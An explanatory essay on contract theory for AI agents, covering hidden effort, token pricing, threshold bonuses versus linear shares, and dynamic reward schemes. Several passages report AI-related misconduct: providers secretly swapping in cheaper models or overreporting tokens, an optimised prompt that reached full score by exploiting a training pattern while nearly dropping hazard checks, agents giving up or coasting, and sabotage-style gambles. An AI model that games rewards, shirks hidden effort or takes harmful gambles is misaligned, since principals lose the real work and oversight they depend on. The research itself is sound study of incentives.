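# Reward design for agents that choose their effort step by step

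## Hidden effort, rewards and multistep tasks

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how to get good work from someone whose effort one cannot see. The principal wants a task done and sets the reward, and the agent does the work. For example, the principal might be a shop owner and the agent a salesperson, or the principal might be a company and the agent an AI system sent to fix a bug. The agent would rather put in less effort, and the principal sees only a result that depends partly on effort and partly on luck, so the reward has to be based on an imperfect sign of effort. Economists call this problem moral hazard. Bengt Holmström, Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and others built the standard model in the 1970s and early 1980s, and Hart and Holmström shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for their work on contracts.

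In the standard model, the agent chooses its effort once, luck affects the outcome, and the principal pays. In long tasks, the agent can usually change its effort along the way. A salesperson far behind target in November can ease off until January, and a coding agent that has failed the same test six times can submit what it has. A reward scheme that gets full effort from an agent that decides once may therefore fail with one that decides again at every step. This section starts with the one-decision case because the multistep problem is easiest to understand as a departure from it.

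### A single choice of effort

Suppose the agent chooses among several levels of effort. Level i costs the agent c(i) and leads to each possible result with some probability. The principal announces a reward scheme in advance, which sets a payment for each result. Under effort i, the result is worth R(i) to the principal on average, and the average payment is T(i). On average, the agent ends up with T(i) − c(i) and the principal with R(i) − T(i).

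A reward scheme meant to induce effort level i must satisfy two constraints. Incentive compatibility requires that the agent do at least as well at level i as at any other level k, so T(i) − c(i) ≥ T(k) − c(k). Individual rationality, or participation, requires that T(i) − c(i) be at least what the agent would get by declining the task, which is usually set at zero.

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand, in which the result is worth 0, 1 or 7 to the principal.

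| Effort | Cost to agent | Chance of a result worth 1 | Chance of a result worth 7 | Average value | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 | 3 |
| High | 2 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 | 4 |

If the principal could see effort, it would pay 2 for high effort and keep 4 on average. But it sees only the result, and a result worth 1 might come from either medium or high effort. Its best scheme is to pay 3 for a result worth 7 and nothing otherwise. The agent then earns an average of 5/6 × 3 − 2 = 0.5 from high effort and 1/2 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 from medium effort. By convention, the agent settles ties in the principal's favour, so it chooses high effort and the principal keeps 3.5 on average.

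A smaller bonus of 2.4 would still cover the cost of high effort on average, but the agent would choose medium effort because that would leave it 0.2 ahead. The extra half unit is the agent's rent, meaning what it earns above its cost of effort because the principal cannot see that effort. A linear share, which pays a fixed fraction of the result, does worse here. The agent needs half the value before it prefers high effort, which leaves the principal 3 and gives the agent a rent of 1.

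The agent earns rent in this model only because it has limited liability, meaning the least the principal can pay it is zero. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) explains that without this condition, the principal could sell the project to the agent. In the example, the agent would buy it for 4, choose high effort because it would keep everything the project produced, and break even. Economists regard this solution as trivial and unrealistic, since the agent is usually less able than the principal to bear the risk.

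### Effort and reward in an AI system

An AI system's effort is any resource-consuming work it does to improve the result: processing tokens (the fragments of text a language model reads and writes), calling tools, checking its own work and making further attempts. AI companies now offer customers a setting for it. Anthropic's *Effort*, a documentation page for the Claude models, describes a control with up to five levels that changes the amount of text, tool use and hidden reasoning together. The level guides the model but does not set a strict budget. According to the page, in long agent prompts Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, is more likely at the lowest level to skip a search, skip a check or stop early. OpenAI offers a similar control, and its models also adjust within a level, thinking longer on harder problems. It bills the reasoning tokens as output, although customers cannot read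 them. Customers can therefore choose the level and count the tokens, but they have little idea whether the model used them for useful work.

"Reward" has two meanings for such systems. In training, reward is a number that an algorithm uses to make behaviour that scored well more probable. The algorithm does this by adjusting the model's policy, the rule that maps each situation to an action. In deployment, reward can mean money paid to the company that runs the model or to an agent with its own budget.

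*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) formalizes the first meaning by treating the reward function as a contract that the model implicitly accepts or rejects when it receives a prompt. The formalism works, but it doesn't show that a model wants its reward. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward shapes the computations inside a model, and that deep reinforcement learning agents generally do not come to value the reward signal itself. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt raises a related doubt about the second meaning. Kolt points out that pay-for-performance relies on self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack, and that their poor work is often due to a lack of competence.

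The theory of hidden effort applies to a language model only where training, pricing or the task makes effort lower the objective. If a training run gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no deduction for tokens, then effort doesn't lower the reward, and moral hazard gives no reason to expect shirking. A length penalty, which deducts more as the number of tokens grows, creates a trade-off between accuracy and effort. This doesn't require the model to want to save effort, because training favours whichever policy scores best after the deduction.

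Pricing creates the trade-off more directly, since the provider does pay for computation. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen observe in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (2024) that a provider paid a fixed price per token can raise its margin by secretly answering with a cheaper model. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) points out that the provider is also tempted to report more tokens than the model produced, because revenue rises in proportion to the reported count. A flat subscription instead rewards the provider for doing less. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) recommend paying for results, and they model the AI agent as maximising payment minus cost, though they concede that this partly conflates the agent with its provider. As evidence, they cite a drop in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which its creator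 Boris Cherny traced to letting the model decide how long to think and setting the default effort to a middle level. The drop is good evidence that a provider economised, but much weaker evidence that the model weighs money against work.

Dane Malenfant's *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) gives a model the choice of answering a local question for a reward of 0.35 or, at a cost k, uncovering a hazard hidden in a partner's case, which makes the team succeed. The prompt states the costs and the model's share of the team's reward. When the partner's behaviour is scripted, uncovering the hazard earns the model more than answering the local question only if its share exceeds 0.35 + k. Across nine values of k, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched between the options close to that threshold, with average errors of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024 respectively. Sol never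 uncovered the hazard when its share was just below the threshold and always did when its share was just above it.

Two other models did not switch. Claude Fable 5 uncovered the hazard in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so lost it reward, although it identified the higher-reward option every time when asked. In its written reasons, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first. An explicit loss of reward can change a model's choices much as the theory predicts, but a model can also understand the loss and not act on it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it, and that designers should measure whether it does.

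### How many tokens a share of the result buys

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, work out the one-decision model for an agent that runs a language model at its own expense. The agent picks a number of tokens x. Quality, measured as accuracy on a set of questions, follows

q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where M is the ceiling the model approaches and k sets how fast it gets there. Each token costs c, in units of what a point of quality is worth to the principal. The principal sees quality, sees neither the tokens nor the choice of model, and pays a linear share a. The agent therefore maximises a·q(x) − cx.

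The first token raises the agent's payment by aMk and costs c. If aMk is no greater than c, the agent spends nothing, because later tokens add even less. The lowest share at which work becomes worthwhile is the activation threshold,

t = c/(Mk).

When the agent's share a is above t, the agent keeps generating tokens until the reward from one more token equals its cost, which happens at x = (1/k) ln(a/t). Quality is then M(1 − t/a), and the principal keeps (1 − a)M(1 − t/a). A larger share raises quality but leaves the principal a smaller fraction of the value. The principal's payoff is highest at a = √t.

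The table shows the results of four possible shares when t = 0.04. All results except the tokens are fractions of the ceiling M.

| Agent's share | Tokens, in units of 1/k | Quality | Principal keeps | Agent's net gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| 0.4 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 3.22 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

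The principal's best share is 0.2, and quality reaches 80% of the ceiling. An agent that kept the whole result would raise quality to 96% and spend exactly twice as many tokens. That ratio holds for any t, since ln(1/√t) is half of ln(1/t). The principal deliberately chooses the lower effort because better work would cost more in rent than it is worth to the principal. If the agent could pay an entry fee, the principal would hand over the whole result and charge 0.83M. Limited liability forbids the fee, and Sreenivas and Larson show that the principal then does best with no fixed payment in either direction.

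Their agent also chooses between a cheap model and a stronger, more expensive one. It usually switches to the stronger model at a particular share, and the principal may have to pay more than √t to trigger the switch. For example, with the values fitted for the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, a principal that wants the larger model has to offer 0.37, although √t for that model is about 0.23.

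The curve was fitted to results from six small open-weight models on 2,962 mathematics problems and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, using the fraction each model had answered correctly by any given number of tokens. The fit was close (R² of 0.98 or more) once the curve included an initial stretch in which accuracy stays at zero. This stretch ranged from 134 tokens for the smallest Llama on mathematics to 1,009 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The counts came from single full-length runs, so the curve shows how soon answers arrive but not what a model might do differently if it knew it had only 300 tokens.

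Learning algorithms then searched for the contract by trial and error. The agent was a bandit learner, a program that tries options repeatedly and shifts towards those that give higher rewards. Each round it received a random share, picked a model and one of 21 token budgets, and earned its share of the accuracy on 16 questions minus the token cost. After 2,000 rounds, its switching points were typically within 10–15% of the predicted ones (0.41 against 0.37 for the Llama pair). A second learner, acting as the principal, tried 21 shares against the trained agent for 3,000 rounds and settled near the theoretical best.

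This mainly confirms the algebra on noisy data and shows less about how language models behave, because the bandit maximises profit by construction and its inputs were built from the form of the paper's own solution. When three larger language models made the decisions instead, with the profit objective in the prompt, they all moved towards the more expensive model as the share rose, but bought too few tokens to maximise profit.

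### Rewarding the result or the steps

In the benchmark, the reward depends on one number at the end. In a long task, a principal can often also observe part of the trajectory, the sequence of situations and choices from start to finish. Outcome supervision rewards a trajectory only for its final result, such as whether the code passed the tests. Process supervision evaluates and rewards individual steps, such as whether a file was sensible to open or whether a line of a proof follows from the last. In contract terms, process supervision gives the principal more signs of hidden effort, but it relies on an evaluator that can be wrong.

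Another experiment by Malenfant shows that an agent's final score can rise even as it almost stops checking for hazards. An automatic optimiser rewrote the instructions of Muse Spark 1.1, one of the models that had not switched, to raise its total score in the game. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of opportunities in which the model paid to uncover the hazard fell from 51% to 0.3%. In the training cases, the hazard was always the most attractive-looking option, and the optimised instructions used this pattern to avoid it without checking. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke the pattern and to zero when he reversed it. The score included a charge for checking, and the optimised instructions earned the reward within the rule as written. Whether rewarding the check itself would have been better depends on whether the principal wanted the check or only the result.

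### Plans and policies

Sreenivas and Larson's agent buys its tokens in a single decision. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* describes existing contract models for AI as one-shot or per-service, and Dütting and colleagues list sequential decisions among the directions that contract design has only partly explored. When decisions are sequential, the agent can follow a policy, which lets each step's effort depend on what has happened so far, instead of a plan that fixes the effort for every step at the start. An agent that chooses whether to work at each of three steps, and gets good or bad news after each, has 8 possible plans and 128 possible policies. A reward scheme that makes working at every step the best plan may therefore not make it the best policy.

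A two-step task is enough to show this. Working costs the agent 1 per step, and work in the first step brings good news half the time. After good news, the task succeeds with probability 0.9 if the agent works again and 0.5 if it does not. After bad news, or if the agent did not work in the first step, the probability is 0.1 if it works in the second step and 0 if it does not. The principal pays the agent 5 if the task succeeds.

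An agent that must commit in advance works in both steps, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 5 − 2 = 0.5. Working only in the first step would yield 0.25, working only in the second would yield a loss, and doing nothing would yield 0. Suppose the same agent sees the news before deciding on the second step, where work costs 1. After good news, work adds 0.4 to the chance of success, worth 2 to the agent, so it continues. After bad news, work adds only 0.1, worth 0.5, so it stops. Being able to stop raises its expected gain from 0.5 to 0.75.

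To keep the agent working after bad news, the principal would have to pay 10 for success, which would raise the agent's rent to 3. If success is worth 30 to the principal, the second effort after bad news is worth 3 and costs 1, so it is worth making. But the principal keeps only 10 on average if it pays 10, compared with 11.25 if it pays 5 and lets the agent give up.

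## Threshold bonuses and linear shares when effort can be adjusted

In the two-step task, the agent gave up after bad news. If the principal pays a bonus for reaching a target, the agent may also coast, meaning it stops working once it has secured the bonus. A three-step task is enough to show both behaviors.

### A three-step example

At each of three steps, the agent chooses whether to work, at a cost of 1. Work raises the chance that the step succeeds from 0.25 to 0.75. The principal counts the successes at the end and pays a threshold bonus if there are at least two.

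An agent that fixes its effort in advance has a 0.844 chance of earning the bonus if it works at all three steps and a 0.656 chance if it works at only two. Working at the third step adds 0.1875 to its chance, so the agent does it only if the bonus is at least 1/0.1875 = 5.33. With that bonus, the principal on average gets 2.25 successes and pays 4.5.

Now suppose the bonus is still 5.33, but the agent sees the result of each step before it chooses its effort for the next. Its choices are easiest to find by starting at the last step. If the agent already has two successes, it has won the bonus and more work adds nothing. If it has none, it can no longer win the bonus. If it has exactly one, working raises its chance of winning the 5.33 bonus by 0.5, which is worth 2.67, so it works. Its continuation value (the future reward it expects, net of effort) is therefore 5.33 with two successes,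 3 with one and 0 with none.

At the second step, succeeding instead of failing raises the agent's value from 3 to 5.33 if the first step succeeded, and from 0 to 3 if it failed. Working raises the probability of success by 0.5, so it is worth 1.17 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. The same calculation gives 1.25 for the first step. All three exceed the cost of working, so the agent always works at the first two steps. It works at the third only if it has exactly one success, which happens 37.5% of the time.

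The effort the agent skips could not have affected the bonus, so the principal still pays 4.5 on average. But the average number of successes falls to 1.94.

A linear share of 2 per success avoids this. At every step, whatever the earlier outcomes, working raises the chance of success by 0.5 and so raises expected pay by 1, which equals the cost of working. Since the agent settles ties in the principal's favour, it always works. The principal gets 2.25 successes on average for an average payment of 4.5, whether or not the agent can adjust its effort.

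This comparison is unfair to the threshold because 5.33 is the bonus needed for full effort from an agent that cannot adjust. An agent that can adjust makes no effort at the third step when the result there cannot affect its bonus, so a smaller bonus is enough. A bonus of 4 gets it to work at the first two steps and lowers the average payment to 3.375. If a success is worth V to the principal, the principal keeps an average of 1.94V − 3.375 with this bonus and 2.25V − 4.5 with the linear share, so the bonus is better when V is below 3.6. At those values, a bonus of 6.67 for three successes out of three is better still. It beats the linear share until V reaches about 4.9, although the agent stops making an effort after the first failure.

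| Scheme | Agent's choice of effort | Steps worked | Successes | Pay | Agent's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.33 for two or more | In advance | 3 | 2.25 | 4.50 | 1.50 |
| 5.33 for two or more | Step by step | 2.38 | 1.94 | 4.50 | 2.13 |
| 2 per success | Either | 3 | 2.25 | 4.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 for two or more | Step by step | 2.38 | 1.94 | 3.38 | 1.00 |
| 6.67 for all three | Step by step | 2.31 | 1.91 | 2.81 | 0.50 |

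### When giving up suits the principal

Kräkel and Schöttner (2014), in *Optimal Sales Force Compensation*, solve a two-step version of this problem in which the principal may attach any payment to any sequence of successes and failures. The agent has limited liability, as in the example. With the example's costs and chances, the principal's best scheme depends on V as follows:

- Up to 2.57, it pays nothing and accepts low effort.
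- Between 2.57 and 6, it pays a bonus of 4 for two successes, and the agent gives up if the first step fails.
- From 6 upwards, it pays 2 per success, and the agent works at both steps.

The bonus leaves the agent a rent of 0.5, half of what it earns from the linear share. As in the earlier two-step task, this saving in rent can outweigh the lost effort.

The principal has to stick to this plan after the first step fails, which may be hard. A principal with V above 3 would then gain by offering a new payment of 2 for success at the second step, and the agent would accept. But an agent that expects this offer has less reason to work at the first step. Kräkel and Schöttner find that when the two sides can renegotiate in this way, the linear share is best for any V above 3, so the range of V in which the bonus is better shrinks to between 2.57 and 3.

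The argument for the bonus also assumes that the principal gives something up when it rewards the agent. That is true when the reward is money, but a developer saves nothing by giving lower scores in training. Suppose a developer trains a model on the three-step task with an effort charge of 1 per step. Any reward above 2 per success makes work worthwhile at every step. A threshold bonus of any size gives the model no reason to work once it has reached the threshold or can no longer reach it. Similarly, if a coding agent is rewarded only when its program passes every test, and one test is beyond its ability, the reward gives it no reason to make the program pass the others.

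### Sales quotas

Most of the field evidence on coasting and giving up comes from salespeople. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes a salesperson with a monthly target. If she is far below it near the end of the month, or has already passed it, she may hold sales back to get a head start on the next month's bonus. Holmström calls this gaming common and cites a 1998 study by Paul Oyer, which found that manufacturers sell more at the end of their fiscal year, and less at the beginning, than in the middle, even after allowing for the ordinary calendar cycle. Changes in effort probably explain some of this pattern, but salespeople can also produce it by cutting prices or persuading customers to buy earlier or later.

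Whether quotas hurt the firm is less clear. Rigoglioso (2011), describing research by Harikesh Nair and colleagues at Stanford, reports that sales at a Fortune 500 company rose by $1 million a month after it removed quotas. Schöttner, in *Optimal Sales Force Compensation in Dynamic Settings*, cites a pharmaceutical company whose productivity rose by 24% when it replaced bonuses with commissions. By contrast, Kräkel and Schöttner cite a 2008 study in which Thomas Steenburgh found that bonuses lead some salespeople to work less when they are unlikely to make quota, but that others' extra output more than makes up for this.

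In *Do Bonuses Enhance Sales Productivity?*, Chung, Steenburgh and Sudhir estimate how a sales force responded to a plan that combined several kinds of reward, and find that the bonuses raised productivity among all types of salespeople. The plan also addressed each failure in the three-step example. Commissions on sales above the quota kept the best performers working after they had reached it, and quarterly bonuses helped weaker performers keep pace. In a survey of 266 companies cited by Schöttner, 24% used only commissions, 37% only bonuses and 35% both. The evidence is much stronger for the prediction that effort changes near a threshold than for a general rule against thresholds.

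### Mirrlees's penalty for disasters

The economic argument for linear shares began with a puzzle that James Mirrlees posed in 1975. In his model, the result equals the agent's effort plus normally distributed noise, and the agent chooses its effort once. The agent is risk-averse, so the principal has to compensate it for any uncertainty in its pay. Mirrlees showed that the principal can get nearly the same outcome as if it could see effort by paying a fixed wage and imposing a severe penalty only when the result is disastrously bad.

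This works because a disaster is strong evidence of low effort. Suppose effort is either 1 or 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The table shows three cutoffs and the smallest penalty that makes the agent work at each one, measured in the agent's utility as a multiple of the cost of effort.

| Cutoff | Chance of penalty with effort | Chance without effort | Penalty needed | Expected penalty with effort |
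|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 6 | 7.4 | 0.17 |
| −3 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 740 | 759 | 0.024 |
| −5 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 3.5 million | 3.5 million | 0.003 |

As the cutoff falls, the penalty grows without limit, but an agent that works is so unlikely to incur it that the expected penalty shrinks towards zero. The principal therefore has to pay the agent almost nothing extra for bearing risk. Limited liability rules the scheme out because it caps how much the agent can lose.

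Even without limited liability, the scheme fails if the agent can watch its running total. Suppose the same task is spread over a month, with the noise building up evenly and the cutoff set at −3. Halfway through, an agent that has worked and had average luck has a total of 0.5. If it stops working then, its chance of ending below −3 is about 1 in 2.7 million. Working for the rest of the month would reduce the expected penalty by about 0.0003 of the cost of a full month's effort, but would itself cost half as much as a full month's effort. So the agent stops, and starts again only if bad luck brings its total close to the cutoff.

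Holmström explains that the penalty scheme depends on the agent controlling only the average of a normal distribution. An agent that can adjust its effort in response to its running total can produce almost any distribution of final results, including one that narrowly avoids the penalty with little work.

### Holmström and Milgrom's linear scheme

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, worked out the principal's best pay scheme when the agent can adjust its effort over time. In the simplest version, the agent chooses its effort in each period after seeing all earlier results, then sells one unit or none. The principal pays at the end and may base pay on the whole sequence of sales. The best scheme pays the same base amount and the same bonus per sale in every period, so total pay is linear in the number of sales.

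The proof relies on exponential utility. The agent's utility is 1 − e^(−r(m − k)), where m is money, k is the cost of effort in money, and r measures how much the agent dislikes risk. An agent that has already earned w and stands to gain a further z evaluates

e^(−r(w + z)) = e^(−rw) × e^(−rz).

Past earnings multiply the value of every future outcome by the same factor, so they cannot change which option is best. The agent therefore faces the same choice in the last period whatever has happened before, and the principal can do no better than offer the same incentive after every history. The same reasoning then applies to the period before it, and so on back to the start.

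In the continuous version, the running total follows Brownian motion, which means that a stream of tiny, independent shocks moves it. The agent's effort sets the average rate at which the total rises but doesn't affect the size of the shocks. The best scheme is again linear, and the agent works at a constant rate. The problem therefore reduces to a single choice of effort under a linear share, and the principal only has to find the slope.

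Let the agent choose effort e at a cost of ce²/2, where a larger c means that extra effort becomes expensive faster. The result is x = e plus normal noise with variance s², and the principal pays ax + b. An agent with exponential utility values a normally distributed payment at its average minus r/2 times its variance. Its payoff, in money, is therefore

ae + b − ce²/2 − ra²s²/2.

The agent chooses e = a/c, the point at which the reward from a little more effort equals its cost. The principal gets (1 − a)e − b. Since b only moves money from one side to the other, the best slope is the one that maximises the sum of the two payoffs. After substituting a/c for e, this sum is

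a/c − a²/(2c) − ra²s²/2,

and it is largest at

a = 1/(1 + rcs²).

The agent's share of each extra unit falls when the agent is more averse to risk (r), when the result is a noisier sign of effort (s²), or when effort responds less to reward (a larger c). If rcs² is 1, the agent gets half of each extra unit, and if the noise variance then halves, its share rises to two thirds. If r is zero, the share is 1, and the principal sells the project to the agent for a fixed fee. A training algorithm that maximises average reward corresponds to r = 0, so under this model there is no reason to weaken a reward because it is noisy.

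This model has no limited liability, so the agent has to pay when a bad enough result makes ax + b negative. This is why the linear share is always best here but a bonus can beat it in the three-step example, even though the agent can adjust its effort just as freely in both.

### How much depends on the assumptions

In *Tractability in Incentive Contracting*, Edmans and Gabaix (2009) list four conditions for the 1987 result that pay is linear in profit: exponential utility, a cost of effort measured in money, normal noise and continuous time. The first two prevent past luck from affecting present effort. Usually, an agent that has done well is richer, which can change its attitude to risk and makes an extra dollar matter less to it, while another hour of work is as tiring as before. In *A Continuous-Time Version of the Principal-Agent Problem*, Sannikov (2007) allows for such effects and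 finds that the best scheme is close to linear over short periods but not over long ones.

The linear result also requires that the agent can adjust its effort continuously. Edmans and Gabaix cite Mueller (2000), who found that a linear scheme is no longer optimal if the agent can change its effort only at set moments, even if there are very many of them. In discrete time, the original result makes pay linear in the number of times each kind of event occurs. Pay is then linear in sales if the only events are a sale and no sale, but it need not be linear in profit if there are more kinds of event.

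Edmans and Gabaix drop all four conditions by changing the order of events. In their model, the agent sees each period's noise before choosing its effort for that period. The scheme must then make effort worthwhile for every possible value of the noise, not just on average, and few schemes can. If effort costs money, the cheapest scheme that secures a given level of effort is linear, whatever the distribution of the noise and the agent's attitude to risk. If effort is tiring and money matters less to a richer agent, pay has to rise more steeply at higher levels to keep the agent working. The drawback is that the model excludes measurement error, such as a grader's random mistake in scoring finished work, because the agent must see the noise before acting. *Robust contracting with additive noise* (Carroll and Meng, 2016) uses the same order of events with a risk-neutral agent and limited liability,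 and shows that it can justify linear schemes there too, under further conditions.

Schöttner keeps limited liability and looks for the cheapest way to get full effort at every step when the principal sees only the total number of successes. The answer depends on which step is hardest to motivate, measured by the cost of effort divided by the amount it adds to the chance of success. If the last step is the hardest, or all are equally hard, equal pay per success is cheapest. A bonus costs more in this case because it may be out of reach by the step where the agent most needs encouragement.

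If an earlier step is harder, combining a linear share with a threshold bonus can be cheaper than a linear share alone. Suppose there are two steps with the usual chances, and work costs 1.5 at the first and 1 at the second. A pure linear share must pay 3 per success, or 4.5 on average. Schöttner's formula pays 2 for one success and 5.33 for two, which gets the same effort for an average of 3.75. The extra reward for two successes motivates work at the first step, and the payment of 2 for one success keeps the agent working if that step fails.

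Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute their result partly to the agent's large range of strategies, which lets it exploit complicated schemes. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, argues instead that the result comes from the problem being the same at every moment. Schöttner's results support Carroll's explanation, because her agent can adjust effort freely and the linear share still loses its advantage when the steps differ. Freedom to adjust explains why a linear share produces steady effort, but steady effort may not be best for the principal. In search tasks, where an agent keeps trying until it finds something good, the best linear share can perform far worse than the best general scheme.

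### When the principal does not know the agent's options

The principal also needs to know less to set a linear share. In Kräkel and Schöttner's two-step model, if a second customer turns up only half the time, the bonus for two sales has to rise from 4 to 6.67, but the right commission is still 2 per sale. The principal therefore needs to know how often customers turn up only when setting the bonus.

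Carroll's general argument assumes that the principal knows only some of the agent's possible actions and doesn't know how likely any others are. The principal judges each scheme by its worst possible average outcome. Both sides are risk-neutral, and the agent has limited liability.

In Carroll's example, the agent receives a third of the output. The principal knows of an action that would earn the agent 400 on average after costs. Whatever else the agent can do, it will choose something that earns it at least 400, so its average payment is at least 400. The principal receives twice as much as the agent, so it is guaranteed at least 800 on average. If the agent's share is a, the principal's guarantee is (1 − a)/a times what the agent could earn after costs from the actions the principal knows of.

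A threshold bonus can give a much weaker guarantee than a linear share. Suppose the known action costs 100 and produces 1,000 or 2,000 with equal probability. A one-third share and a bonus of 500 for reaching 1,000 both pay the agent 500 on average, which leaves it 400 after costs. But the agent might also have a free action that produces 1,000 with probability 0.81 and nothing otherwise. Under the bonus, this action would earn the agent 405 on average, so it would switch and the principal would keep only 405. Under the one-third share, the action would earn the agent only 270, so it would not switch.

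Carroll proves that no single scheme, whatever its shape, guarantees the principal more than the best linear share. Any guarantee has to come from a link between the agent's payoff and the principal's, and a linear share ties the two together as closely as possible. If the principal knows of only one productive action, the best share is the square root of the ratio of its cost to its average output. Here that is √(100/1,500), or about 0.26, which raises the guarantee from 800 to 825. Sreenivas and Larson's best share for token spending has the same form. It is the square root of the lowest share at which work is worthwhile for the agent.

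The agent acts only once in Carroll's model, but the argument extends to long tasks. A policy of coasting or giving up has a cost and produces some distribution of results, so it counts as one more action the principal may not have foreseen. Carroll warns against using the theorem to justify linear schemes when the principal knows the agent's options, because the best share is then generally different. He also notes that a principal could probably improve its guarantee by choosing randomly between schemes.

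A more serious limitation for AI is that the worst the agent can do in this model is produce nothing. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, points out that the result excludes actions that could severely harm the principal, such as corporate sabotage, and that excluding them would be unwise for an AI agent.

Limited liability makes the problem worse. Suppose the agent on a one-third share finds a free gamble that produces 3,000 half the time and destroys 10,000 the other half. The agent gets 1,000 if the gamble succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, so it expects 500 and prefers the gamble to the known action. The principal expects to lose 4,000. A larger share would make the gamble even more attractive to the agent. One open problem on AISI's list is how a principal should trade off a lower chance of such harm against a less useful model.

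## Promised future reward, for agents that plan and agents that learn

A principal can reward work at one step by improving what the agent can expect to earn from the next step onward. The agent then works partly to protect or increase those later earnings. This can cost the principal less than paying for each step separately, but it only motivates agents that take future rewards into account.

### A two-step example

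A task has two of the steps used earlier, where work costs the agent 1 and raises the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.75. With a linear share of 2 per success, the agent works at both steps and earns a rent of 0.5 at each.

Now suppose the principal pays for the second step only if the first succeeds. After a failure, the agent has nothing left to earn and stops working. After a success, it expects a rent of 0.5 from the second step. The agent works at the first step only if success there is worth 2 more to it than failure. The expected rent provides 0.5 of that, so the principal needs to pay only 1.5 for the first success. The agent's total rent falls from 1 to 0.5.

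The principal could also pay nothing for the first success and 4 for the second, which is the bonus for two successes from the previous section. The agent would then expect 0.75 × 4 − 1 = 2 after a first success and 0 after a failure. In both versions, a first success is worth 2 to the agent and a failure is worth nothing, so the agent has the same reason to work at the first step. The principal pays 2.25 on average either way.

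### Why one number can replace the history

Stephen Spear and Sanjay Srivastava showed in 1987 that, to set payments in an endlessly repeated task, the principal needs to track only the agent's continuation value, rather than everything that has happened so far. The continuation value is the future reward the agent expects, net of effort.

Hoffmann and Pfeil (2012) give the reason in *Dynamic Principal Agent Models*. Suppose the principal replaces the rest of a scheme with another that has the same continuation value. The agent's earlier choices depended on how much it expected to earn afterwards, not on how the principal would deliver it, so those choices stay the same. The principal can therefore use the cheapest scheme that delivers the value it owes, whatever history led to that value.

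Let W be the value the principal owes at the start of a step. The principal chooses the utility of the agent's pay after success and after failure, u₊ and u₋, and the continuation values that follow, W₊ and W₋. If work costs h and raises the chance of success by d, the agent works when

(u₊ + δW₊) − (u₋ + δW₋) ≥ h/d,

where δ is the weight the agent puts on the next step compared with this one. In the example, h/d is 1/0.5 = 2. The choices must also keep the promise. If p is the chance of success with work, this means

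p(u₊ + δW₊) + (1 − p)(u₋ + δW₋) − h = W.

The method fails if the agent can carry something hidden from one step to the next. Sannikov gives the example of secret savings, which would make the agent's incentives depend on how much it had saved as well as on what the principal owed it.

### Rogerson's rule for spreading reward

William Rogerson had already found in 1985 that the best scheme for a risk-averse agent makes later pay depend on earlier outcomes. Suppose the agent values an amount of money c at √c, working lowers its utility by 1, and the probabilities are the same as before. The table shows the cheapest scheme that gets the agent to work at both steps and gives it an average net utility of 3.5.

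| First step | Pay at first step | Pay if second step succeeds | Pay if second step fails | Average pay at second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 9 | 12.25 | 2.25 | 9.75 |
| Failure | 4 | 6.25 | 0.25 | 4.75 |

A first success raises pay at both steps. Spreading the reward this way exposes the agent to less risk than putting it all in the first payment, so the principal needs to pay the agent less for bearing risk. The scheme costs 16.25 on average, compared with 16.63 for a scheme without memory, which would have to pay 10.56 for each success and 1.56 for each failure.

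Under Rogerson's rule, the cost of giving the agent a little more utility today must equal the expected cost of doing so tomorrow. This cost is 1 divided by the agent's marginal utility of money. If tomorrow's expected cost were lower, the principal could save money by postponing some of the reward.

This rule does not favor backloading, which means placing reward late in the trajectory, in general. Average pay rises from one step to the next in the example, but it would stay flat with logarithmic utility. In both cases the agent would like to save some of its early pay, so pay arrives sooner than it would choose. Hoffmann and Pfeil call this frontloading and explain that an agent with less to live on later is easier to motivate then. Sannikov observes that pay can follow many paths over time and still satisfy the rule.

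### Sannikov's continuous model

The case for backloading is clearer in Sannikov's model, where the agent works continuously and has limited liability. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's continuous version, output X rises at a rate equal to the agent's effort a, plus noise. The principal pays the agent a flow of money c, worth u(c) in utility, and effort costs the agent h(a). Both sides discount the future at rate r. If the agent makes the effort the principal wants, its continuation value changes according to

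dW = r(W − u(c) + h(a)) dt + rY(dX − a dt).

The first part works like a debt that the principal owes the agent. It grows with interest, falls when the principal pays the agent, and rises when the agent exerts effort, which the principal must compensate later. The second part raises the agent's value when output is higher than the expected a dt and lowers it when output is lower. Y sets how strongly the value responds to the difference.

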